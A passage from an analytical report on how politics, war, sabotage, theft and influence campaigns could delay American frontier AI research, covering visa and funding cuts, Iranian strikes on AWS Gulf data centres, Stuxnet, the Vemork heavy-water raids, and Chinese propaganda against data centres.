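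Student visas probably matter more in the long run because many of the labs' foreign researchers first came to the United States to study. The State Department stopped scheduling new student visa interviews for about three weeks in mid-2025, then resumed with checks of applicants' social media accounts. The government said this was to protect national security. In a survey by the Institute of International Education, American universities reported 17% fewer new international students that autumn than a year earlier.

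The survey covered every subject, so the fall among future AI researchers could have been larger or smaller. It also measured arrivals at universities, and someone who started a doctorate in 2025 would usually not finish until about 2030. Any effect on the frontier labs is therefore mostly still to come. By 2030, AI may be doing much of the work those students would have done.

### Science funding and government shutdowns

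The National Science Foundation funds much of the basic computer science research at American universities. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House proposed cutting its budget by about 57%, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress enacted about $8.75 billion, a cut of roughly 3%.

Research funding can also be disrupted in ways that enacted budgets don't show. In 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand existing grants, saying they no longer matched its priorities. A university cannot easily keep a research group together while it waits for new money. A 43-day government shutdown, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, then halted new awards.

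The frontier labs were barely affected. Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 than the National Science Foundation receives in a year, and it released Claude Haiku 4.5 during the federal government shutdown. The damage to university research might take years to show up in the labs' models.

Another government shutdown could affect the labs more directly than the 2025 shutdown did, because the government now reviews their models. If CAISI's testers went on leave, a lab would have to postpone its launch or release the model without their approval.

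### Tariffs and limits on data centres

In January 2026 Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, citing national security and the need to make more of them at home. But the tariff exempted chips for American data centres and for research in the United States, so it had little effect on AI labs.

Without those exemptions, a lab with a fixed chip budget could have bought 20% fewer. In the worked cut-off above, planned deliveries would fall from 150 units to 120, and the lab would finish the year with 220 units instead of 250. Under the proportional rule that is a delay of 1.7 months:

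1 − (ln 2.2 / ln 2.5) ≈ 0.14 of a year

The rule tends to overstate the effect of sudden shocks, and the lab could borrow more or cut other spending. A tariff would have to be far higher, or apply to a lab already short of money, to do serious damage.

Local opposition to data centres has interrupted more projects. Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and some local governments have refused permits or paused construction. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It added another $98 billion, blocked and delayed together, over the following three months. (Foreign accounts have tried to inflame the dispute, and a few opponents have turned to violence.)

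These totals overstate the lost capacity because they include projects that may go ahead later or in another town, and because developers often explore several sites for one data centre. The opposition may have raised costs and pushed construction elsewhere, but it did not visibly slow the growth of the world's AI compute in 2025.

Developers could not escape a national ban by moving to another state. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs and environmental review. They want AI companies to prove that their products are safe and to share the wealth they create. Critics fear that a ban would give China the lead in AI.

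The bill would also ban AI chip exports to countries without comparable rules. No country currently has such rules, according to the Center for AI Safety, so American companies could not ship the chips to data centres abroad instead. They could still replace old chips with newer ones in existing buildings, which would add some computing power without using more electricity, but those gains would run out within a few years. The moratorium would have no end date if Congress failed to agree on the required laws. Of all these measures, the bill would be the most likely to cause a very severe delay if it passed.

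### A disputed election or a seized laboratory

No government has seized a frontier lab, and the United States has not yet had a constitutional crisis that stopped AI research. The June episode gives some idea of how quickly one might unfold. Anthropic publicly disagreed with a single letter but obeyed it, and within hours every customer had lost access to two models. The Pentagon case suggests that courts can restrain the government, but only partly and over months.

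The withdrawal was short largely because both sides wanted to end it. An administration official told Axios that Trump did not want to hurt the industry, and his government had good reasons to let American companies sell their best models. During a disputed election, officials might care more about who controlled the technology. Two rival authorities could also give a lab or its cloud provider contradictory orders, and a company that feared prosecution by the eventual winner might shut down its systems until the dispute ended.

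If the government seized a lab, it would presumably want the models, so it would have reason to keep the chips running. The greater danger would be losing staff, because some might resign and security rules might exclude foreigners. If the government seized only one lab, many of the people who left could move to its competitors, and the field would lose little. If it seized all the frontier labs at once, the delays in the table above would be a better guide to the effect on research.

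Trump has suggested that AI companies give the government shares, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026), but part-ownership would not require the government to run the research. The delays so far have been small, but a crisis could be more disruptive. In each of these cases, the labs kept their chips and most of their staff and had one recognised government to negotiate with, and a deeper upheaval could remove any of those.

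## What wartime strikes and domestic violence against data centres have shown

In 2026 Iran disabled computers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, by attacking its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

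### What Amazon confirmed and what Iran claimed

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February. The next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck one of its buildings and started a fire, according to 404 Media. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that AWS blamed drones a day later.

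| Date in 2026 | Reported attack | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two sites in the UAE and damage one in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed all three on 2 March |
| Late March | Drones disrupt the Bahrain region again | Amazon confirmed a disruption but not a direct hit |
| 1 April | A strike damages Amazon's operations in Bahrain | Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed an attack and a fire; an unnamed source identified Amazon |
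| 21 July | Cruise missiles destroy Amazon's main site in Bahrain, according to Iran | None at the time from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States |

In April, Bahrain lost a second group of data centres, which took the whole AWS region offline (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with several cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) points out that AWS's public status page had already shown Bahrain as unavailable for months, which made the claim hard to check. Two weeks later, a CNN article in Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), treated the attack as fact and reported that satellite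 images showed extensive damage to the site. Earlier attacks could have caused some of that damage. The July strike probably happened, but Iran's claim to have destroyed the site is still unconfirmed.

### Lost data and slow repairs

The March strikes disrupted banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). An early assessment in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* called the disruption extensive and the damage moderate, but the damage proved more severe. On 30 April AWS said repairs would take several more months, and it suspended billing in the meantime. It had already waived customers' charges for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, or about 0.4% of its revenue in the following quarter.

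Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that AWS concluded in mid-September that it could not restore any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one part of the UAE region. AWS continued work on the rest of the UAE region and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE, and the damage in Bahrain also affected more than one zone. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the damage in Bahrain was more than its services were designed to withstand. Customers with copies in another country fared much better, and most had resumed work elsewhere by September.

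Repairs were slow partly because the strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting had done further harm. Amazon also had little reason to install expensive new equipment in Bahrain while Iran was still attacking the country. Replacements were scarce too. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, said people did not realise how little computing capacity was available.

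### Why Iran chose data centres

The economic explanation for the attacks on data centres is that they make the Gulf states look unsafe to investors. These states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies and reduce their dependence on oil. RUSI adds that technology companies drive much of the growth in the American stock market, so hitting them also puts pressure on President Trump. Iran can do this kind of damage with cheap drones.

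Iran said its March strikes were meant to reveal how the sites supported enemy forces, and after the July attack it said that Amazon served American military intelligence. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon Web Services, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran.

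None of this shows that the damaged buildings did military work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they did, because cloud companies do not publish where they run each customer's work and can easily move it. The economic motive therefore better explains why Iran chose these sites, while the military motive explains why it considered American cloud companies legitimate targets. On 11 March, an outlet linked to the Revolutionary Guards listed 29 technology sites as targets, all belonging to American companies.

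Iran deliberately attacked American computing, but nothing suggests that it was trying to slow AI research. A lab could likewise lose a data centre because of who owns the building or who else uses it.

### The effect on American AI research

There is no public evidence that any of the damaged sites was hosting a frontier training run. The services that failed in March belonged mostly to banks, government bodies and other regional customers. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that the Gulf attracts AI companies mainly as a place to run inference, because it is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A round trip from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to the Gulf and 150 to 200 milliseconds to the American east coast. Losing a Gulf site would make a lab's products slower for some customers but would have little effect on its research.

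Amazon's AI business grew during the war. AWS's revenue grew 28% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, its fastest rate in 15 quarters (Amazon, 2026), although the war covered only the last month of that quarter. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years to train and run Claude (Fortune, 2026), so the strikes evidently did not deter it from using Amazon.

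AWS customers such as banks could move fairly easily because their software needs few machines. A lab could also keep copies of its models elsewhere, so losing a training site need not destroy much finished work. But the lab would need tens of thousands of chips in one place to resume training, and few are idle. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, puts the availability of data-centre capacity at 1%.

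The war may do more harm to planned capacity than to existing capacity. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI and its partners on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to attack it if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

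OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war cannot be the whole reason, because the partners announced the project in May 2025 and the lease was still unsigned when the fighting began nine months later.

The first 200 megawatts were originally due to open by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*. That is about a tenth of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so a delay of some months would be a minor setback. Losing the full gigawatt would matter more, unless OpenAI built the same capacity elsewhere.

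Soliman thinks the Gulf's plans will survive because its governments still have money, cheap energy and a good location. The investment firm Brookfield has confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar will go ahead. But Soliman wrote in May, before the fighting resumed in July, and he concedes that some American cloud companies are waiting to see how the war ends. Insurance has become more expensive, and some insurers will not cover certain risks. A lasting slowdown in the Gulf would push more data-centre construction back to the United States, where power is already short.

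### Sites on American soil

The damaged data centres were within a few hundred kilometres of Iran. Virginia, which has one of the largest clusters of data centres in the United States, is roughly 10,000 kilometres away, far beyond the range of the drones that Iran used. Only a few countries have missiles that can reach it, and any that fired them would risk nuclear war.

This distance probably protects American sites more than air defence does. Soliman reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones in the war by 6 May, and that about 95% of them failed to hit anything. He concludes that defending data centres is feasible. But the other 5% made 403 hits, and it took very few of those to close an AWS region.

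Distance gives no protection against an attacker who is already in the country, or against hackers. Experts told Axios for *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) that the Pentagon and other security agencies would struggle to replace lost computing capacity during a war. (Covert sabotage, which the next section covers, also avoids the problem of distance.)

The labs' growing reliance on a few very large campuses makes losing one more damaging. Suppose the lab in the cut-off example above, which expects to grow from 100 units of compute to 250, loses one campus on 1 January and cannot replace it that year.

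| What the campus held | Compute after one year | Delay under the proportional rule | Delay under Tadepalli's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the lab's chips | 240 | 0.5 months | 0.4 months |
| 30% of its chips | 220 | 1.7 months | 1.3 months |
| 30% of its chips, and the space for half the year's new ones | 145 | 7.1 months | 3 to 4 months |

If the lab keeps receiving new chips and has somewhere to install them, it more than replaces even a large loss within the year. The delay becomes serious when the lab also loses the building and power connection needed for its next chips. These figures are for a single lab, and its rivals would carry on as before.

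Soliman recommends that Gulf states spread their capacity over several sites. The same advice applies in the United States, but each additional site needs its own power connection.

### Violence inside the United States

In 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had voted to approve a local data centre, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported the attack, citing the local station Fox 59. The American Security Project says that protesters and anti-AI groups have also used homemade explosives against equipment at data centres, and that intelligence agencies have warned of worse attacks to come. The organisation considers American residents more likely than foreign states to carry out physical attacks on domestic sites.

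These attacks are serious for the people they threaten, but they do not amount to a campaign that could slow AI research. The American Security Project does not say how many attacks there have been or how much damage they did. It cites a survey in which 61% of data-centre professionals named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40% in 2024. The survey measures concern within the industry, and reports about the Gulf may have contributed to the rise.

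The lawful local opposition described above has held up far more construction than violence has. Violence could block more projects if it frightened officials into rejecting them, but it could also discredit the peaceful opponents, who are far more numerous.

### Whether to make data centres critical infrastructure

The federal government recognises 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including energy and communications. Each has a lead agency that can set minimum security requirements. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the 17th, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operators of the largest sites would have to meet federal security standards and report serious incidents, and one agency would coordinate the response to an attack.

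The American Security Project complains that no agency is responsible for data centres as a group, while RUSI says that American regulations already treat them as critical or essential. Both can be true, because data centres can fall under several existing sectors, each with its own agency and rules.

One objection is the cost. The American Security Project estimates that better physical and cyber defences would cost at least $2 billion by 2030, which is under 1% of what Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026. Spare capacity is much more expensive. The organisation also calls for at least $500 billion of investment in computing beyond current projections, partly so that other sites could take over if one failed. A fully fault-tolerant data centre duplicates everything, including the AI hardware, and a lab with a second set of chips would be tempted to use them for research instead of leaving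 them idle.

Another objection is that more regulation would slow construction. The American Security Project itself says that overlapping rules already hold back new data centres and concentrate the market in fewer companies. It cites an estimate that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. If new security rules delayed many projects by a few months, they could set research back more than the attacks they prevented would have. The American Security Project therefore also proposes faster permits for power projects, but Congress could easily pass the security rules without speeding up permits.

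Security standards would also do little against a military strike. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centres are in effect giant warehouses, and that owners cannot do much to harden them against bombs and drones. CSIS puts more weight on deterrence, and wants the US government to announce that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. It also wants the government to consider acting as a backup insurer. Such an announcement might have made Iran hesitate, but it could commit the United States to fighting over a commercial building abroad. Backup insurance would encourage companies to keep building in dangerous places at taxpayers' risk.

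Compulsory reporting is easier to justify than the rest of the package. It would cost little, and the American Security Project says companies now rarely tell the authorities or the public about physical intrusions. Until they do, nobody can say with much confidence whether attacks on American data centres are becoming more common.

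## What the record of sabotage, theft and influence campaigns shows

Iran announced its attacks on Amazon's data centres, but a government that wanted to slow American AI research without risking a war would probably act in secret. It could sabotage a data centre, which would remove computing capacity or, if the tampering were subtle, leave researchers unsure whether to trust their results. It could steal a lab's models and methods. The lab would keep its chips and staff, but its lead over the thief would shrink, and it might adopt security measures that slow its work. It could also spread propaganda against data centres, hoping that officials will refuse to permit them.

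As of December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed that anyone sabotaged an American frontier lab. The best evidence on how much delay sabotage can cause comes from older attacks on nuclear programmes.

### How long Stuxnet delayed Iran

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel built to wreck the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, a reprint of a 2012 New York Times investigation, reports that the attacks began in 2008. The last attack, in 2010, temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running.

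Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused range from nothing to two years. Ralph Langner, a German consultant who was among the first to analyse the code, told Katz in *Stuxnet virus set back Iran’s nuclear program by 2 years* that Iran would need two years to recover. The Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government thought that was too high, because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered.

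Inspectors' data partly support the sceptics. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than would normally fail, even though the machines were unreliable. Their institute concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium, Dawn reported. That stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

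Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any impact circumstantial and suggests that Iran may even have gained from the attack. It became more careful about protecting its plants, while other countries wrongly believed the programme had suffered a major setback. But she concedes that enrichment might have grown faster without the worm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*

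If Iran lost a fifth of its centrifuges for six months, it lost a tenth of a year's enrichment, or about five weeks, so broken machines alone cannot explain an 18-month delay. The rest would have to come from postponed expansion and Iran's reaction. When a few centrifuges failed, engineers shut down whole groups of 164 to look for the cause. Managers fired people, and they reportedly distrusted their instruments so much that they posted staff inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

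In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), David Sanger, who wrote the New York Times investigation of the sabotage, says nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built far better centrifuges without it. The estimates of a two-year setback and of no setback differ partly because the first compares Iran's progress with its plans and the second compares it with its past output.

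Stuxnet also took a lot of work. American and Israeli agencies spent months studying the plant, and American national laboratories tested the worm on replica centrifuges. The CIA had spent years sabotaging Iranian equipment by simpler means, with relatively little effect.

### Germany's heavy water

German physicists in the Second World War needed heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons and so helps sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The only plant that made it in quantity was at Vemork, in occupied Norway. The Allies attacked this supply four times, according to *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995).

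| Date | Operation | Effect on the supply |
|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | British troops try to reach the plant in gliders | None; 41 men died in crashes or after capture |
| February 1943 | Nine Norwegian soldiers blow up the part of the plant that concentrates heavy water | No production for five months |
| November 1943 | 173 American bombers attack the site | Little damage to the concentration plant, but Germany stopped production |
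| February 1944 | Three saboteurs sink a ferry carrying the remaining stock | Most of the cargo lost |

Germany received about 2.5 tonnes of heavy water from Vemork, roughly half what it might have had without the attacks. Yet the historian Ole Kristian Grimnes concludes that the loss had only a modest effect on the German nuclear programme. Germany had given up on a bomb by the autumn of 1942, before the first attack, because its scientists did not expect to finish one during the war. The shortage probably contributed to their failure to build a working reactor, as did Allied bombing and the low priority given to funding the work.

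Physics World's *A daring raid* adds that Germany's reliance on heavy water was itself a mistake; the American project used graphite. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* takes the opposite view of the sabotage, arguing that the months of delay may well have prevented a German victory. The dates are strong evidence against this, because Germany had already dropped its bomb project and so was not a few months from a bomb.

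Losing half of its heavy water at Vemork did little harm to the German nuclear program because other problems were holding it back more. American AI labs have plenty of money, and compute may be their tightest limit, so losing half of their compute would probably hurt them more.

### Whether an AI programme would recover faster

A frontier lab could replace lost equipment faster than Iran or wartime Germany did. In the cut-off example above, a lab has 100 units of compute and expects another 150 over the year. If saboteurs destroyed a fifth of its compute, about the share of its centrifuges that Iran lost, evenly spaced deliveries would replace it in seven weeks. Under the proportional rule, the lab would end the year about a month behind schedule.

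That calculation assumes the lab still has somewhere to install the new chips. Some of Amazon's damaged sites in the Gulf were still out of service after more than six months, which suggests that repairs to buildings and power systems can take much longer. Repairs to the heavy-water plant took two months at most, but production took longer to resume.

The delay from lost trust is harder to estimate. A lab that suspected tampering might shut down healthy chips, as Iran shut down working centrifuges, or repeat sound experiments. Unlike the Iranians, it could rerun a suspicious experiment on separate machines and compare the results. Stopping all research for a month to check its systems would set the lab back about a month, or more if it then had to throw away earlier work.

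### Gladstone AI's warning

The best-known warning about sabotage of AI data centres comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by the founders of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and data-centre executives. They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

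An attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, according to the report covered in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The published version of the report sensibly leaves out the details, so readers cannot check the price, the chance of success or the repair time.

Harris and Harris also learned of two incidents from security officials and data-centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data centre. In the other, a failed attack on a similar site would have shut it down for months had it succeeded. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither names the company. OpenAI said that a former employee's separate claims about its security appeared outdated.

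*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a later study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports Gladstone's warning that AI data centres are vulnerable, but it does not confirm the $20,000 price or the length of the outage. Its two researchers consulted 21 experts in computer and hardware security. They found that the centres are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and that no security standard exists specifically for them. They share Gladstone's concern that the centres depend on some parts made in China, which could withhold replacements after an attack.

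The months-long outages in the Gulf make Gladstone's estimate of the damage more believable. But a $2 billion data centre is small compared with what Amazon alone is investing, and in the earlier example a lab that lost a tenth of its chips fell behind by about half a month, so a single attack of the kind Gladstone describes would probably cause a minor delay. Simultaneous attacks on many sites could do serious damage, but the attacker would find it much harder to deny responsibility.

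Security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed see a real possibility that an American lab will come close to building superintelligence, and that China will steal what it needs to copy the work and then sabotage the lab in a way that is hard to trace. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed deterrence regime, relies on states fearing this kind of sabotage. The scenario is plausible, but it is a forecast rather than an account of past events.

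### Chinese access to American utility networks

In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI announced that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. The hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. China denies this. IAPS also notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years.

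The agencies did not describe this as a campaign against AI. If an attack cut power, a data centre would lose it along with nearby hospitals and factories, so the damage to research would be mostly incidental. An intruder with access to a utility's network also may not be able to cause a long blackout.

A short power cut would do little lasting harm to a lab. Data centres normally have backup generators, and developers save a model's state regularly during training, so they can resume from the last saved copy. A cut of a few days would delay training by not much more than a few days. The timing is more worrying, because a war over Taiwan, the crisis most likely to prompt an attack on a lab's power, could also stop the supply of new chips. Labs would then lose the use of installed compute when they could not replace it.

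### Thefts of AI secrets

Thefts are better documented publicly than sabotage, partly because prosecutors have taken a theft case to court. Most of the cases below come from Harris and Harris. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS described the Nvidia theft to Perrigo, and IAPS describes the breach at OpenAI.

| Victim | What happened | Known link to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Google | An engineer took AI trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese firms | A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026 |
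| Microsoft | Hackers obtained a key that opened customers' sensitive cloud data | Chinese state backing |
| OpenAI | An intruder breached the company in 2023 | None, in OpenAI's judgement |
| Nvidia | Criminal gangs stole intellectual property | None known |
| Unnamed technology company | Attackers stole intellectual property from an AI data centre | Not stated |

None of these cases involved the confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing weights, but did not say which models' weights. Weights are easier to protect than ideas. IAPS points out that weights can take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. A departing employee can memorise an algorithm and describe it to others, and better algorithms may account for most of the progress in AI.

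Google could continue its own research after the engineer took its secrets. The harm is that a rival may catch up sooner. Outsiders cannot tell how much theft has helped Chinese labs, because those labs also learn from published papers and from distillation.

Tighter security could directly slow a lab that has been attacked. Former insiders told Harris and Harris that many labs have weak controls because their culture has favoured speed. If stricter rules made research staff 10% less productive, algorithmic progress would run at 0.9^0.55, or 94%, of its normal pace by Tadepalli's formula. If algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress, the lab would lose about half a month of progress a year.

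Harris and Harris consider insiders a major problem and note that many frontier researchers are Chinese nationals. On the estimates given earlier, losing 30% of the research labour at every lab would set progress back by more than a month each year. A broad ban on Chinese nationals could therefore slow American research more than the thefts do, although it might also stop a rival from catching up.

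### Posts against American data centres

In June 2026, OpenAI said it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how one group posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Its members asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons, which fake accounts on X posted beside links to real news stories. The other group attacked American tariffs and was linked to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

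OpenAI thinks the people behind the data-centre posts probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents. OpenAI could not determine which institution the tariff group belonged to, and it does not say how many accounts it banned.

The posts reached very few people, and most attracted little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate how far an influence campaign spreads. That category covers activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading further.

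In August, X announced that it had found 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm (Walker, 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy policy. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that nobody had engaged with (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). X's announcement received 3.2 million views.

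OpenAI lists the same hashtag among those its data-centre group used, so the two companies were probably describing overlapping activity. Linvill's search may have missed posts that used other hashtags. OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, both need new data centres, so a foreign conspiracy would have been a convenient explanation for public opposition. OpenAI's conclusion that the campaign changed little is more believable because it goes against this interest.

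In 2022, a Chinese network of fake accounts attacked the Australian company Lynas Rare Earths over its plan for a processing plant in Texas. The network later targeted the Canadian company Appia and the American company USA Rare Earth after announcements of new production in North America. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant both concluded that the aim was to damage China's competitors.

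OpenAI points out that China's government made rare earths a priority in its 2021 five-year plan, and that its leaders did the same for AI in their 2025 recommendations for the next plan. The precedent is good evidence of a motive, but OpenAI does not claim that the earlier campaign against rare earths projects stopped any of them.

*China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), by the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes the people behind the 2026 posts as working for Beijing and calls for sanctions on such contractors. But OpenAI's evidence points to provincial clients and does not show that China's central leadership ordered the campaign.

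### The response in Congress and the home-grown opposition

In June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief it on Chinese, Russian and Iranian propaganda against data centres. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a campaign he linked to China, according to *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (Nomani, 2026). *Blanche urged to investigate alleged foreign influence in fight against data centers* (Mizell, 2026) reports that other Republicans took similar concerns to the acting attorney general in July.

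The requests continued in the autumn, when two House Republicans accused China of using tax-exempt organisations against data centres and urged the tax authorities to investigate, according to Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. In December, Representative Pat Fallon asked the Justice Department to examine possible Chinese links to opposition to a $5 billion project in Maryland, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*. Some lawmakers are suspicious, but their requests are not evidence that a foreign government organised the opposition.

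The House committee's letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. That is close to the $46 billion of projects that Data Center Watch counted as delayed nationwide up to March 2025, so the two figures may well overlap, and neither measures foreign influence.

Polls suggest that most of the opposition is home-grown. In an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March. The posts that Linvill found can hardly explain the rise, because they were from January, before it began, and X had suspended the accounts after two or three posts each.

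The opposition also crosses party lines. In a YouGov poll that Walker cites, 60% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 33% of Republicans said new data centres were bad for the country. Collins (2026) says in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* that Republicans lead 55% of data-centre opposition. Officials from both parties have backed local moratoria.

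Foreign propaganda therefore seems to have had almost no effect on construction so far. A better-run campaign might matter in a close vote on a single project, but it would add to opposition that already exists.

### Hidden attacks and exaggerated ones

Some sabotage may have escaped notice. Stuxnet's designers wanted Iran to blame bad parts or incompetent engineers, and at first the Iranians could not explain the failures. Chips in large clusters break down even without an attacker, so a lab could also mistake sabotage for ordinary hardware failure. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they detect. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about its 2023 breach, and IAPS says most AI companies have no duty to report such incidents.

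Secrecy can also make sabotage look more effective than it is. When the United States was developing Stuxnet with Israel under President Bush, American officials hoped it would dissuade Israel from bombing Iran, so they needed Israel to believe the attacks were working. Operations that achieved little, such as the CIA's earlier efforts in Iran, get less attention than famous ones. Security consultants may gain clients by making alarming claims, which outsiders cannot disprove when the company involved is unnamed.

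Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, considers Stuxnet a prime example of how secrecy hinders research, according to the Hertie School's *Stuxnet revisited*. Even the date of the main damage is uncertain. Albright and colleagues date the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010, but officials told The New York Times that a similar number failed after the worm became public in the summer of 2010.

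A rough calculation shows how much depends on undetected cases. Five frontier labs over the four years from 2023 to 2026 make about 20 lab-years without a confirmed act of sabotage. If every attack became public and each year carried the same independent risk, an annual risk of 14% per lab would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − 0.14)^20 ≈ 0.05

A risk much above 14% would therefore be unlikely. If only half of all attacks became public, that limit would rise to 28%. If only one in ten did, the clean record would set no useful limit.

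## What strategic theory and war games predict

A foreign government would deliberately disrupt American AI research only if it feared the results of that research more than the consequences of an attack. No government is confirmed to have sabotaged an American frontier lab, so past cases cannot show when one would. Strategists try to predict this from what a rival would gain and lose, while war-game designers have people play the decision makers and observe what they do.

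### The theory of mutual sabotage

The best-known theory is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025. They expect states to sabotage any rival project close to giving one country sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return.

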